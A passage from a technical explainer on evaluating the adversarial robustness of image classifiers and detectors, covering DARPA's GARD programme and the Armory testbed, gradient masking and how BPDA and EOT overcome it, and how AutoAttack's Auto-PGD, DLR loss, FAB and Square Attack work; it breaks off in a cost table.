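A second dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, addresses this problem with green screens. It has 15 scenes with screens of three shapes, photographed from several distances, heights and angles. Armory computes a patch for the detector under test and inserts it digitally, adjusted to the scene's lighting. Patches computed with PGD made the baseline detector report the attacker's chosen object in 99% of cases, with or without JPEG compression. The detector's average precision for the attacker's chosen objects, which is high when the attack works, was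 91% on the green screens and 5.7% on the original APRICOT photographs. The photographs are therefore a much easier test, but the gap doesn't measure the benefit of a fresh attack alone, because part of it must come from the patches meant for other detectors and from the changes that printing and photography make to a pattern.

Other scenarios use images from CARLA, a driving simulator. For object detection, Armory reports mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer nonexistent ones. It also counts the two kinds of error separately. On 20 test images, the Robust DPatch attack lowered the baseline detector's mAP from 0.79 to 0.72, and the Adversarial Patch attack lowered it to 0.38. Under Adversarial Patch, the detector missed 40% of the real objects, up from 16%, and reported about 43 nonexistent objects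 per image, up from four. The sample is very small, though the difference between the attacks is large.

These results also show that attacks cannot always be swapped for one another. Armory has no figure for Adversarial Patch against this detector with JPEG compression. The attack needs gradients through the whole system, and the defence was not fully differentiable because Armory's developers had not written JPEG compression in PyTorch. The only result for the defended detector therefore comes from the weaker attack.

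### The GARD programme

Armory came out of GARD, a DARPA research programme. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA complained that evaluations of robustness often relied on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security". Most research dealt with small digital changes to still images. DARPA wanted tests with sound and video, physical attacks, poisoned data and limits on computing power.

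The programme also barred organisations chosen to develop defences from working on the testbed, and a government evaluator designed the scenarios. This removes the temptation to choose a convenient attack. DARPA restricted the programme to published attacks, but a new defence may resist all of those and still fail against an attack designed for it. Armory partly makes up for this by calling for such adaptive attacks in its scenarios and including tutorials on writing them with its code.

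DARPA planned to score defences with two ratios. Let N be the accuracy of the undefended model without an attack, P its accuracy under attack, M the accuracy of the new defence under attack, and B that of an existing defence under attack, such as adversarial training:

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The first measure, the defence figure of merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence recovers. The second compares the defence's gain with that of the existing defence. For images, DARPA wanted a figure of merit above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

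Armory's satellite results show how much the figure depends on the attack. JPEG compression scores (40 − 6)/(93 − 6) = 0.39 against the faint pattern, above the first target, but (21 − 23)/(93 − 23) = −0.03 against the patch. The final target was extremely ambitious. If PGD reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to zero, the top RobustBench model of April 2026, at 73.71% robust accuracy, recovers 0.77 of the loss. CIFAR-10 is also far smaller than the datasets DARPA had in mind.

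For the second ratio, DARPA wanted the new defence for sound and video to gain 100 times as much as the existing one by the third phase. No defence can gain more than 100 percentage points, so this is possible only if the existing defence gains one point or less.

Armory's public documentation gives results for its baseline models and defences, but not for the defences that GARD's research teams built. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* links individual versions to the programme's sixth, seventh and eighth evaluations, the last in October 2023, but also omits the teams' scores. The published material shows how the tests worked and how badly simple defences did, but not whether any team met DARPA's targets.

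In December 2021 DARPA publicly released tools from its GARD programme, including Armory, ART and APRICOT. The partners were Two Six Technologies, IBM, the research organisation MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research (DARPA, 2021). MITRE had made datasets and scenarios for Armory. Google Research contributed "test dummies", plausible-looking defences that are known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding the faults. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, compared the release to cryptography, where open attempts to break a system have improved the technology.

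### What remains in use

Armory now has two versions. The original became GARD-Armory, which is reserved for members of the GARD programme, according to a notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. GARD-Armory's code last changed more than two years ago. Everyone else is supposed to use armory-library, which Two Six Technologies reworked from the same code.

The newer version of Armory is an ordinary Python library, so users no longer write a configuration file for a container. According to its documentation, an evaluation now consists of "chains", each of which combines data, a model, metrics and, optionally, an attack. One chain might test the model on ordinary images and another on attacked ones, with everything else the same. The library is easier to fit into existing code, but users have to record their software versions themselves if they want others to repeat the test exactly.

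The rewrite also narrowed the library's scope. It now specialises in evasion, with poisoning planned for future releases, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*. Three people made 73 changes to the code in the year to about August 2025, so the project was still active then. The latest recorded change dates from mid-2025, and the package had only 61 downloads in a month, far fewer than ART. Ecosyste.ms also lists it as requiring ART 1.15.1, which lacks the later correction to ART's wrapper for PyTorch object detectors.

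Part of the work has moved to JATIC, the Pentagon's programme for AI testing software, which helped to pay for armory-library. IBM built HEART, a hardened extension of ART, for the same programme. HEART covers image classification and object detection. According to *Projected Gradient Descent*, a page of IBM's documentation, it supports only images, while ART also handles video. NIST's testbed, Dioptra, is a separate project that doesn't continue Armory. Neither armory-library nor HEART replaces all of GARD's scenarios, and researchers still need the archived code to repeat the poisoning tests.

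## Why do attacks set up by hand often overstate robustness?

CleverHans, ART and Armory all leave the attack's settings to the user. In 2018, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues complained in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that many papers on new defences simply ran PGD with its default settings. PGD can fail on a model that has plenty of adversarial examples because its step size is wrong, it stops too early, its loss is unsuitable or the gradients are useless.

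### Step size, iterations and restarts

If its steps are too small, PGD uses them all before it can reach the edge of the ε-ball. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions into computer networks. They ran ten steps of PGD and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3. The average was 0.776 with steps of 0.005 and 0.674 with steps of 0.1. With FGSM, which takes only one step, it was 0.713, so PGD with the smaller steps was weaker than the attack it is supposed to improve on. Ten steps of 0.005 move an input value by at most 0.05, so under most of these budgets the attack could not reach the edge of the ball. This is a simpler explanation than the one Rajhans and Khawarev give, which is clipping at the edge.

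Steps can also be too large. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compared three step sizes in a ten-step attack with a budget of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. It measured success by how much worse the detectors became at separating real images from generated ones. The attack scored 64.8% with steps of 0.01, 57.6% with steps of 0.03 and 40.1% with steps of 0.05, which are larger than the whole budget. When the budget doubled, steps of 0.03 worked best.

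One common rule sets the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. *The Shape of Events* (2026) still measures robustness this way, with ten steps of PGD. The rule lets the attack cross the ball, but the best step size also depends on the model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020), who created AutoAttack, ran PGD on dozens of published models with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each time with 100 iterations and five starts. A model by Zhang and Xu kept 71.69% accuracy under the smallest steps and 62.52% under the largest, while a model by Chan and colleagues kept 1.89% under the smallest and 9.67% under the largest. AutoAttack therefore adjusts the step size as it runs.

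Mosbach and colleagues also varied the number of iterations and random starts. They tested two defences that need little compute on handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3. Logit squeezing penalises large logits during training, and clean logit pairing trains the model to give similar logits to pairs of ordinary images.

| Model | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
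|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Both defences had given the loss many local maxima, where every small step lowers it, so PGD got stuck unless it happened to start in a good place. The strongest attack computed up to two million gradients per image, compared with 40 for the default, which helps to explain why nobody had run it before.

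Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed clean logit pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) but claimed only that it resists black-box attacks, so these white-box results don't refute them. Their main method, which pairs ordinary images with adversarial ones, did better and kept 88.9% accuracy on the digits. However, the accuracy of a model they released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

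A weak attack may still rank models correctly, but this is not guaranteed. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two designs of image model and finds that three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate without changing which design did worse. On CIFAR-10, however, Mosbach and colleagues' logit squeezing model had higher accuracy than an adversarially trained model under default PGD (27.0% against 16.0%) but lower accuracy under the strongest version (1.7% against 6.7%).

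Croce and Hein found that a levelled-off loss is an unreliable sign that an attack has run for enough steps. In their tests, PGD's loss levelled off below the values that their own attack reached, whatever the step size and even with 1,000 iterations. Durgule (2026) later relied on this sign in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recording the loss at each of 20 PGD steps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and concluding from its levelling off that 20 steps were enough.

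Durgule also warns that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. Two adversarially trained models ended with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but one had a robust accuracy of 8.35% and the other 68.24%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the losses come from attacks with ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the models' accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, which fits their similar curves. The study does show that a loss curve at one attack budget is a poor guide to accuracy at a larger one.

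### When the loss gives no direction

Even a well-chosen step size is useless if the gradient is zero. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a model gives four classes the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.86, so the weights are −0.14 for the correct class and 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01 for the others. PGD can use this gradient to lower the first logit and raise the rest, mainly the second.

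If we now multiply every logit by 100, the order of the classes stays the same for every image, so the model makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the second class is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, and the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probabilities to 1, 0, 0 and 0.

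| Logits | Probability of the correct class, as computed | Weight of the correct class | Weight of the second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.86 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| (50, 30, 10, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.000000002 |
| (500, 300, 100, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row every weight is zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The failure in the middle row is subtler, because the gradient is nonzero but rounding has removed the correct class's term from it. The attack is then directed at raising the second logit, without accounting for whether the first one rises too.

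An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein tried it on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with ε = 0.031, using 100 iterations of PGD and dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits made PGD work again without changing the model.

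Changing the loss also helped. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it involves no probabilities that could round to zero. The model's accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs and 78.94% under PGD with cross-entropy at all three step sizes, but only 40% to 42% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Atzmon and colleagues had avoided this problem in their own paper, which reported 43.17%.

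*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiplying them by a constant that keeps the rounding error small. With a constant of 1, both (5, 3, 1, 0) and (500, 300, 100, 0) become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0), so the original scale of the logits no longer matters. Larger logits sometimes help the attacker, however. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021), multiplying one model's logits by 10 cut its accuracy under PGD from about 54% to 44%.

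### Three kinds of masked gradient, and how to attack them

Huge logits are one cause of gradient masking. Another is a defence whose design inevitably makes gradients useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguished three kinds of these "obfuscated gradients" and showed how to attack each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.69 has the same code, so the gradient is zero.

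Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, so that the model's answers are genuine, and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. If a preprocessor g barely changes the image, the approximation can be the image itself:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

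The attacker cleans the image with the preprocessing step g, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image. ART does this for feature squeezing by treating the rounding as if it left the image unchanged when it computes the gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless, because it then targeted a different model.

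Models built from decision trees have the same problem even without a defence, since their output stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, on data about phishing websites. The ZOO attack, which estimates gradients by changing one value at a time, lowered average accuracy only from 0.981 to 0.980, and running it for ten times as many steps did not make it more effective. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, lowered average accuracy to 0.362.

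**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use random numbers. One defence by Xie and colleagues resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws t:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

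Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gradient that halves at each stage rounds to zero after 150 stages, and one that doubles becomes too large to represent after 128. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both repair an image through many stages before classifying it. BPDA can skip the whole chain. Alternatively, the attacker can use reparameterisation, which searches only among images that the defence would leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

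Masking can also occur unintentionally. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, reports that certain settings of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, cause it. The review rates the problem as "still evolving" because no single procedure covers deterministic, random and multimodal models.

### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on defences from papers accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They chose all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and kept to each paper's threat model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

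| Defence | Data | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
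| Defense-GAN | MNIST digits | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD and similar | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD and similar | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences. Some of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defence alone. The researchers who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, a method for detecting adversarial examples, told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence.

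The combined versions did little better. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The reported accuracy was too high because the evaluation used the same weak attack that the model had learned to resist in training.

The paper was a turning point because it traced many failures to one cause and provided general attacks that overcome it. Defence papers now often check for masking. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, applies BPDA and EOT to its own defence.

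### Who chooses the attack

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attack that tests it, and a weaker attack gives them a better result. The paper on cascade adversarial training reported 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015 under a strong attack. Athalye and colleagues could not undermine that claim, but it looked poor next to the 80% reported for thermometer encoding at twice that ε. Thermometer encoding was actually less robust than plain adversarial training, so the 80% would have misled anyone who relied on it to choose between the two.

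A team can overstate robustness without being dishonest. Suppose it tries twenty versions of a defence against the same PGD attack and keeps the one with the highest score. That version may be the most robust or just happen to make PGD fail. The team has no incentive from the score to find out which, and a stronger attack takes time to build. Athalye and colleagues also point out that the burden of proof is unequal, since a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

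Some authors misjudged what an attacker could do. Stochastic activation pruning was tested with a single gradient step. Xie and colleagues called an attack over more of their random patterns "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out with EOT and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Croce and Hein found that evaluations could be wrong even when authors tried to follow published guidelines, and they blamed the lack of a test that works on new defences without being tuned to each one.

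Many authors test their own work seriously. *MemLoss* (2025) reports results under AutoAttack and also raises PGD's iterations and restarts, which lowered accuracy only slightly. *DRIFT* compares the computed gradient with the actual change in the loss when the image moves a tiny distance, and finds close agreement. This check can detect a wrong gradient, but it can't show whether an accurate one will lead PGD to a local maximum, as may happen in a model like Mosbach and colleagues' logit squeezing network.

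Researchers who attack other people's defences have an incentive too, because a large drop in accuracy makes a more striking paper. Their results are easier to verify, since anyone with the model can check an adversarial example, but when Athalye and colleagues wrote, only four of the nine defences had complete source code available.

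## How does AutoAttack work?

AutoAttack leaves the person running the test almost nothing to choose. The user supplies a model, labelled images, a norm and a budget ε, and the software runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- Auto-PGD on the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), a loss that ignores the scale of the logits
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
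- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size from start to finish, whereas Auto-PGD begins with large steps, which cross the ε-ball quickly, and shortens them when progress slows. With 100 iterations under the ℓ∞ norm, the algorithm that Croce and Hein published runs as follows:

```
eta    = 2 * eps
x_prev = starting image
x      = project(x_prev + eta * sign(gradient at x_prev))
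best   = whichever of x_prev and x has the higher loss

for k = 1 to 99:
    z     = project(x + eta * sign(gradient at x))
    x_new = project(x + 0.75 * (z - x) + 0.25 * (x - x_prev))
    if loss(x_new) > loss(best):
        best = x_new
    x_prev, x = x, x_new
    if k is a checkpoint and progress is too slow:
        eta = eta / 2
        x   = best
```

Auto-PGD's first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so a pixel value at the bottom of its range can reach the top in one step. With ε = 8/255, that step is 16 brightness levels. Under the ℓ2 norm, Auto-PGD scales the gradient to length 1 before each step.

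The line that computes `x_new` adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. Suppose a pixel value was 120 in the original image and may range from 112 to 128, and the step size is now 8 levels. The last move took the value from 118 to 124, and the gradient now points down. Ordinary PGD would go to 116. Auto-PGD takes three quarters of that step (−6) and adds a quarter of the previous move (+1.5), so the value becomes 119.5. Momentum reduces the zigzagging that large steps cause when the gradient keeps changing sign.

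At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves its step size if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. The second is that the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. Without the second condition, the attack could get stuck in a cycle in which the loss rises for three steps and falls back on the fourth, because three rises in four steps meet the 75% threshold. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far, since short steps are most useful near a good candidate.

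The checkpoints are fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations, rounded up to whole steps. Each is the sum of the periods $d_1, \dots, d_j$ that lead up to it:

$$d_1 = 0.22, \quad d_{j+1} = \max\{d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06\}, \quad p_j = d_1 + \dots + d_j$$

The first period takes 22% of the iterations, and each later one is three percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. The checkpoints are therefore at 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations. The minimum applies after the 87% checkpoint, where the next period would otherwise be 4%. The table shows the result for 100 iterations and ε = 8/255.

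| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed to keep the step size | Step size afterwards, if halved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 levels |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |

The checkpoint at 99 has no practical effect, because the loop ends there.

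Auto-PGD's checkpoints are set as fractions of the iteration budget, so a longer attack explores for longer before it shortens its steps. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on adversarially trained models with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. With larger budgets, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 100 steps would therefore give a weaker attack than a run planned for 100.

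### The Difference of Logits Ratio loss

A good step size cannot help when the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, as it does for models with very large logits. The Carlini-Wagner loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids most of this trouble, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein divide it by another difference between logits, so that the scale cancels out:

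$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5.

| Logits, first class correct | Carlini-Wagner loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | −2 | −0.5 |
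| (500, 300, 100, 0) | −200 | −0.5 |
| (105, 103, 101, 100) | −2 | −0.5 |
| (5, 3, 3, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| (4, 3.5, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| (3.5, 4, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when it is wrong. In the fourth row, two wrong classes are equally close to the correct one, so the loss is lower than in the first row even though the gap is the same. The denominator thus pushes the attack towards images where one wrong class scores well above the others and can overtake the correct one.

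This loss follows whichever wrong class is currently ahead, even if a different class would be easier to reach. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted form, which pushes the image towards one chosen class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

For logits (5, 3, 1, 0) with the second class as target, the targeted loss is −2/4.5, or about −0.44. It needs a different denominator from the untargeted loss to handle cases where the target is the third-highest class. With the untargeted loss's denominator, the loss would then be (1 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −1, and it would have zero gradient because it would stay at −1 as long as the order of the logits didn't change. The targeted form needs at least four classes, and the untargeted form needs at least three.

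AutoAttack runs the targeted attack nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. Croce and Hein found that the targeted form left a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For the model by Zhang and Xu, robust accuracy was 37.54% under the targeted form and 49.40% under the untargeted one. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted form, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted form had five, but four more random starts are unlikely to explain a 12-point gap. On MNIST, the untargeted form was often slightly better.

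### Auto-PGD against ordinary PGD

Croce and Hein tested whether the automatic step size helps by comparing Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 published models reported to have ℓ∞ robustness. These versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack used 100 iterations and five starts, and Croce and Hein repeated the comparison with three losses.

| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD beat the best of the six | Average robust accuracy, best single PGD version | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
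|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The counts come from a demanding test, because Auto-PGD was compared on each model with whichever of the six PGD versions did best on that model. An evaluator using ordinary PGD would have to run all six to match Auto-PGD. The best version on average was PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, and Auto-PGD improved on it by only one to two points. Replacing the cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered Auto-PGD's average by 5.5 points, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size rule on these models.

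On most of the models where Auto-PGD lost, steps of 2ε worked best. Such steps move pixel values from one edge of the range to the other, and they did badly on most other models. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences make the gradient a poor guide, so PGD with huge steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search. Auto-PGD shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, which is the wrong response on these models.

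The Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses give similar average results, but their worst cases differ. On individual models, the Carlini-Wagner loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and at most five points lower. For models trained under the ℓ2 norm, the choice of loss made hardly any difference.

### FAB

FAB looks for the nearest image that the model gets wrong, whatever the budget, so it is a minimum-norm attack. AutoAttack counts its result as a success only if the change is within ε. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the fact that close to any image, each logit behaves almost like a linear function. The decision boundary between the correct class c and another class l is then almost flat, and its distance from the current image x is about

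$$d_l = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|_q}$$

where f stands for the logits, and q is 2 for the ℓ2 norm and 1 for the ℓ∞ norm. The numerator is the lead that the attack has to remove, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which changing the image can remove it.

If the attack simply jumped to the nearest boundary each time, it would find an error quickly but could drift far from the original image. DeepFool, an older attack, has this weakness. FAB therefore pulls every step back towards the original:

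$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,(x + \eta\,\delta) + \alpha\,(x_{\text{orig}} + \eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}})$$

Here δ is the shortest move from the current image to the flat boundary, $\delta_{\text{orig}}$ is the shortest move from the original image to the same boundary, and η is 1.05. Both moves keep the image within the valid pixel range. The weight α is $\|\delta\| / (\|\delta\| + \|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|)$, capped at 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

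A two-pixel image can illustrate one iteration under the ℓ2 norm. The original image is (0.2, 0.2), and earlier iterations have moved the search to (0.4, 0.6).

1. *Choose a boundary.* The correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 1. Changing the image can reduce the lead over A by 20 per unit of distance and the lead over B by 4. The boundaries are therefore 0.1 and 0.25 away, and FAB picks A, although B has the higher logit. Suppose that A's boundary is the line where the first pixel equals 0.5.
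2. *Project both images onto it.* The current image lands on (0.5, 0.6), at a distance of 0.1, and the original on (0.5, 0.2), at a distance of 0.3.
3. *Mix the two.* The weight of the original would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, so the maximum of 0.1 applies. The mixture is (0.5, 0.56).
4. *Overshoot slightly.* Because η lengthens both moves by 5%, the new point is actually (0.506, 0.56), just past the line.
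5. *Step back.* If the model misclassifies this point, FAB saves it if it is the closest error so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back to the original, to about (0.475, 0.524), and begins the next iteration there.

The second pixel has gone from 0.6 to 0.524, although changing it doesn't help cross this boundary. Over many iterations, the search moves along the boundary towards (0.5, 0.2), the closest crossing. At the end, FAB takes three more steps along the line between its best result and the original, in case the model also misclassifies a point slightly closer to the original.

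FAB has no step size to set, since the distance to the boundary determines how far it moves. The scale of the logits doesn't affect it either, because multiplying them by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator of $d_l$ equally. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues at ε = 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy, whether the steps were ε/10 or ε/2. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9% with the smaller steps and 2.5% with the larger ones. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% with the original logits.

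FAB's advantage over PGD is small or absent on models with useful gradients. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, under the ℓ∞ norm, FAB with 100 starts reduced accuracy to an average of 45.47%, compared with 46.07% for PGD. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 26.91%, compared with 27.83% for FAB.

The version described above needs the gradient of every logit in every iteration. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and images of the usual size, that is about 150 million numbers per image. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which skips the first step above and always moves toward the boundary of one chosen class. Any wrong answer still counts as a success. AutoAttack runs this version for nine classes, as it does with the DLR loss.

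### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients, so a defence that spoils them has no effect on it. The attack changes a random square of the image, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best wrong class. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another square.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly shifts each of the red, green and blue values up or down by the full ε. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are particularly sensitive to such stripes. On one undefended ImageNet classifier, the stripes alone were often enough, since the median successful attack needed only one query.

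Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Look up the side length of the square in a fixed schedule and choose a random position.
2. For each colour, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
3. Clip the result to the ε-ball and the valid pixel range.
4. Query the model, and keep the new image only if the correct class's lead has shrunk.

Because of the clipping, adding 2ε always moves a value to the top of its allowed range. For example, if ε is eight levels and a red value was originally 120 but is now 112, adding 16 brings it to 128. If it was already at 128, the sum of 144 is clipped back to 128. Except near black or white, every pixel value therefore differs from its original by the full ε, and the only choice left is whether to raise or lower it.

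The squares shrink over time, much as Auto-PGD's steps do, but on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels, the schedule is:

| From query | Share of the image | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 29 pixels |
| 10 | 40% | 20 |
| 50 | 20% | 14 |
| 200 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 4,000 | 1.25% | 4 |

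Squares work well because they fully cover more positions of a convolutional filter than other rectangles of the same area. A 3 × 3 filter responds most strongly when the change covers all nine of its pixels. A 6 × 6 square has room for 16 complete filter positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle for 14 and a 3 × 12 strip for only 10. In a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues on an undefended ImageNet model with ε = 0.05, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 when it scattered the same number of pixels at random.

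The ℓ2 version has to handle the budget differently because all pixels share it. It picks two windows at random, removes the existing change from one and uses the freed budget to make a stronger change in the other.

Square Attack did well on Mosbach and colleagues' logit pairing models, where PGD had got stuck in local maxima. On handwritten digits, one run of up to 20,000 queries reduced accuracy to 2.6% with logit squeezing and 6.1% with clean logit pairing, roughly matching PGD with 10,000 random starts.

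### The standard version and its cost

The standard version runs the four attacks in a fixed order. Auto-PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, and FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so the number of passes for an image that survives everything is easy to work out:

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of a run | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
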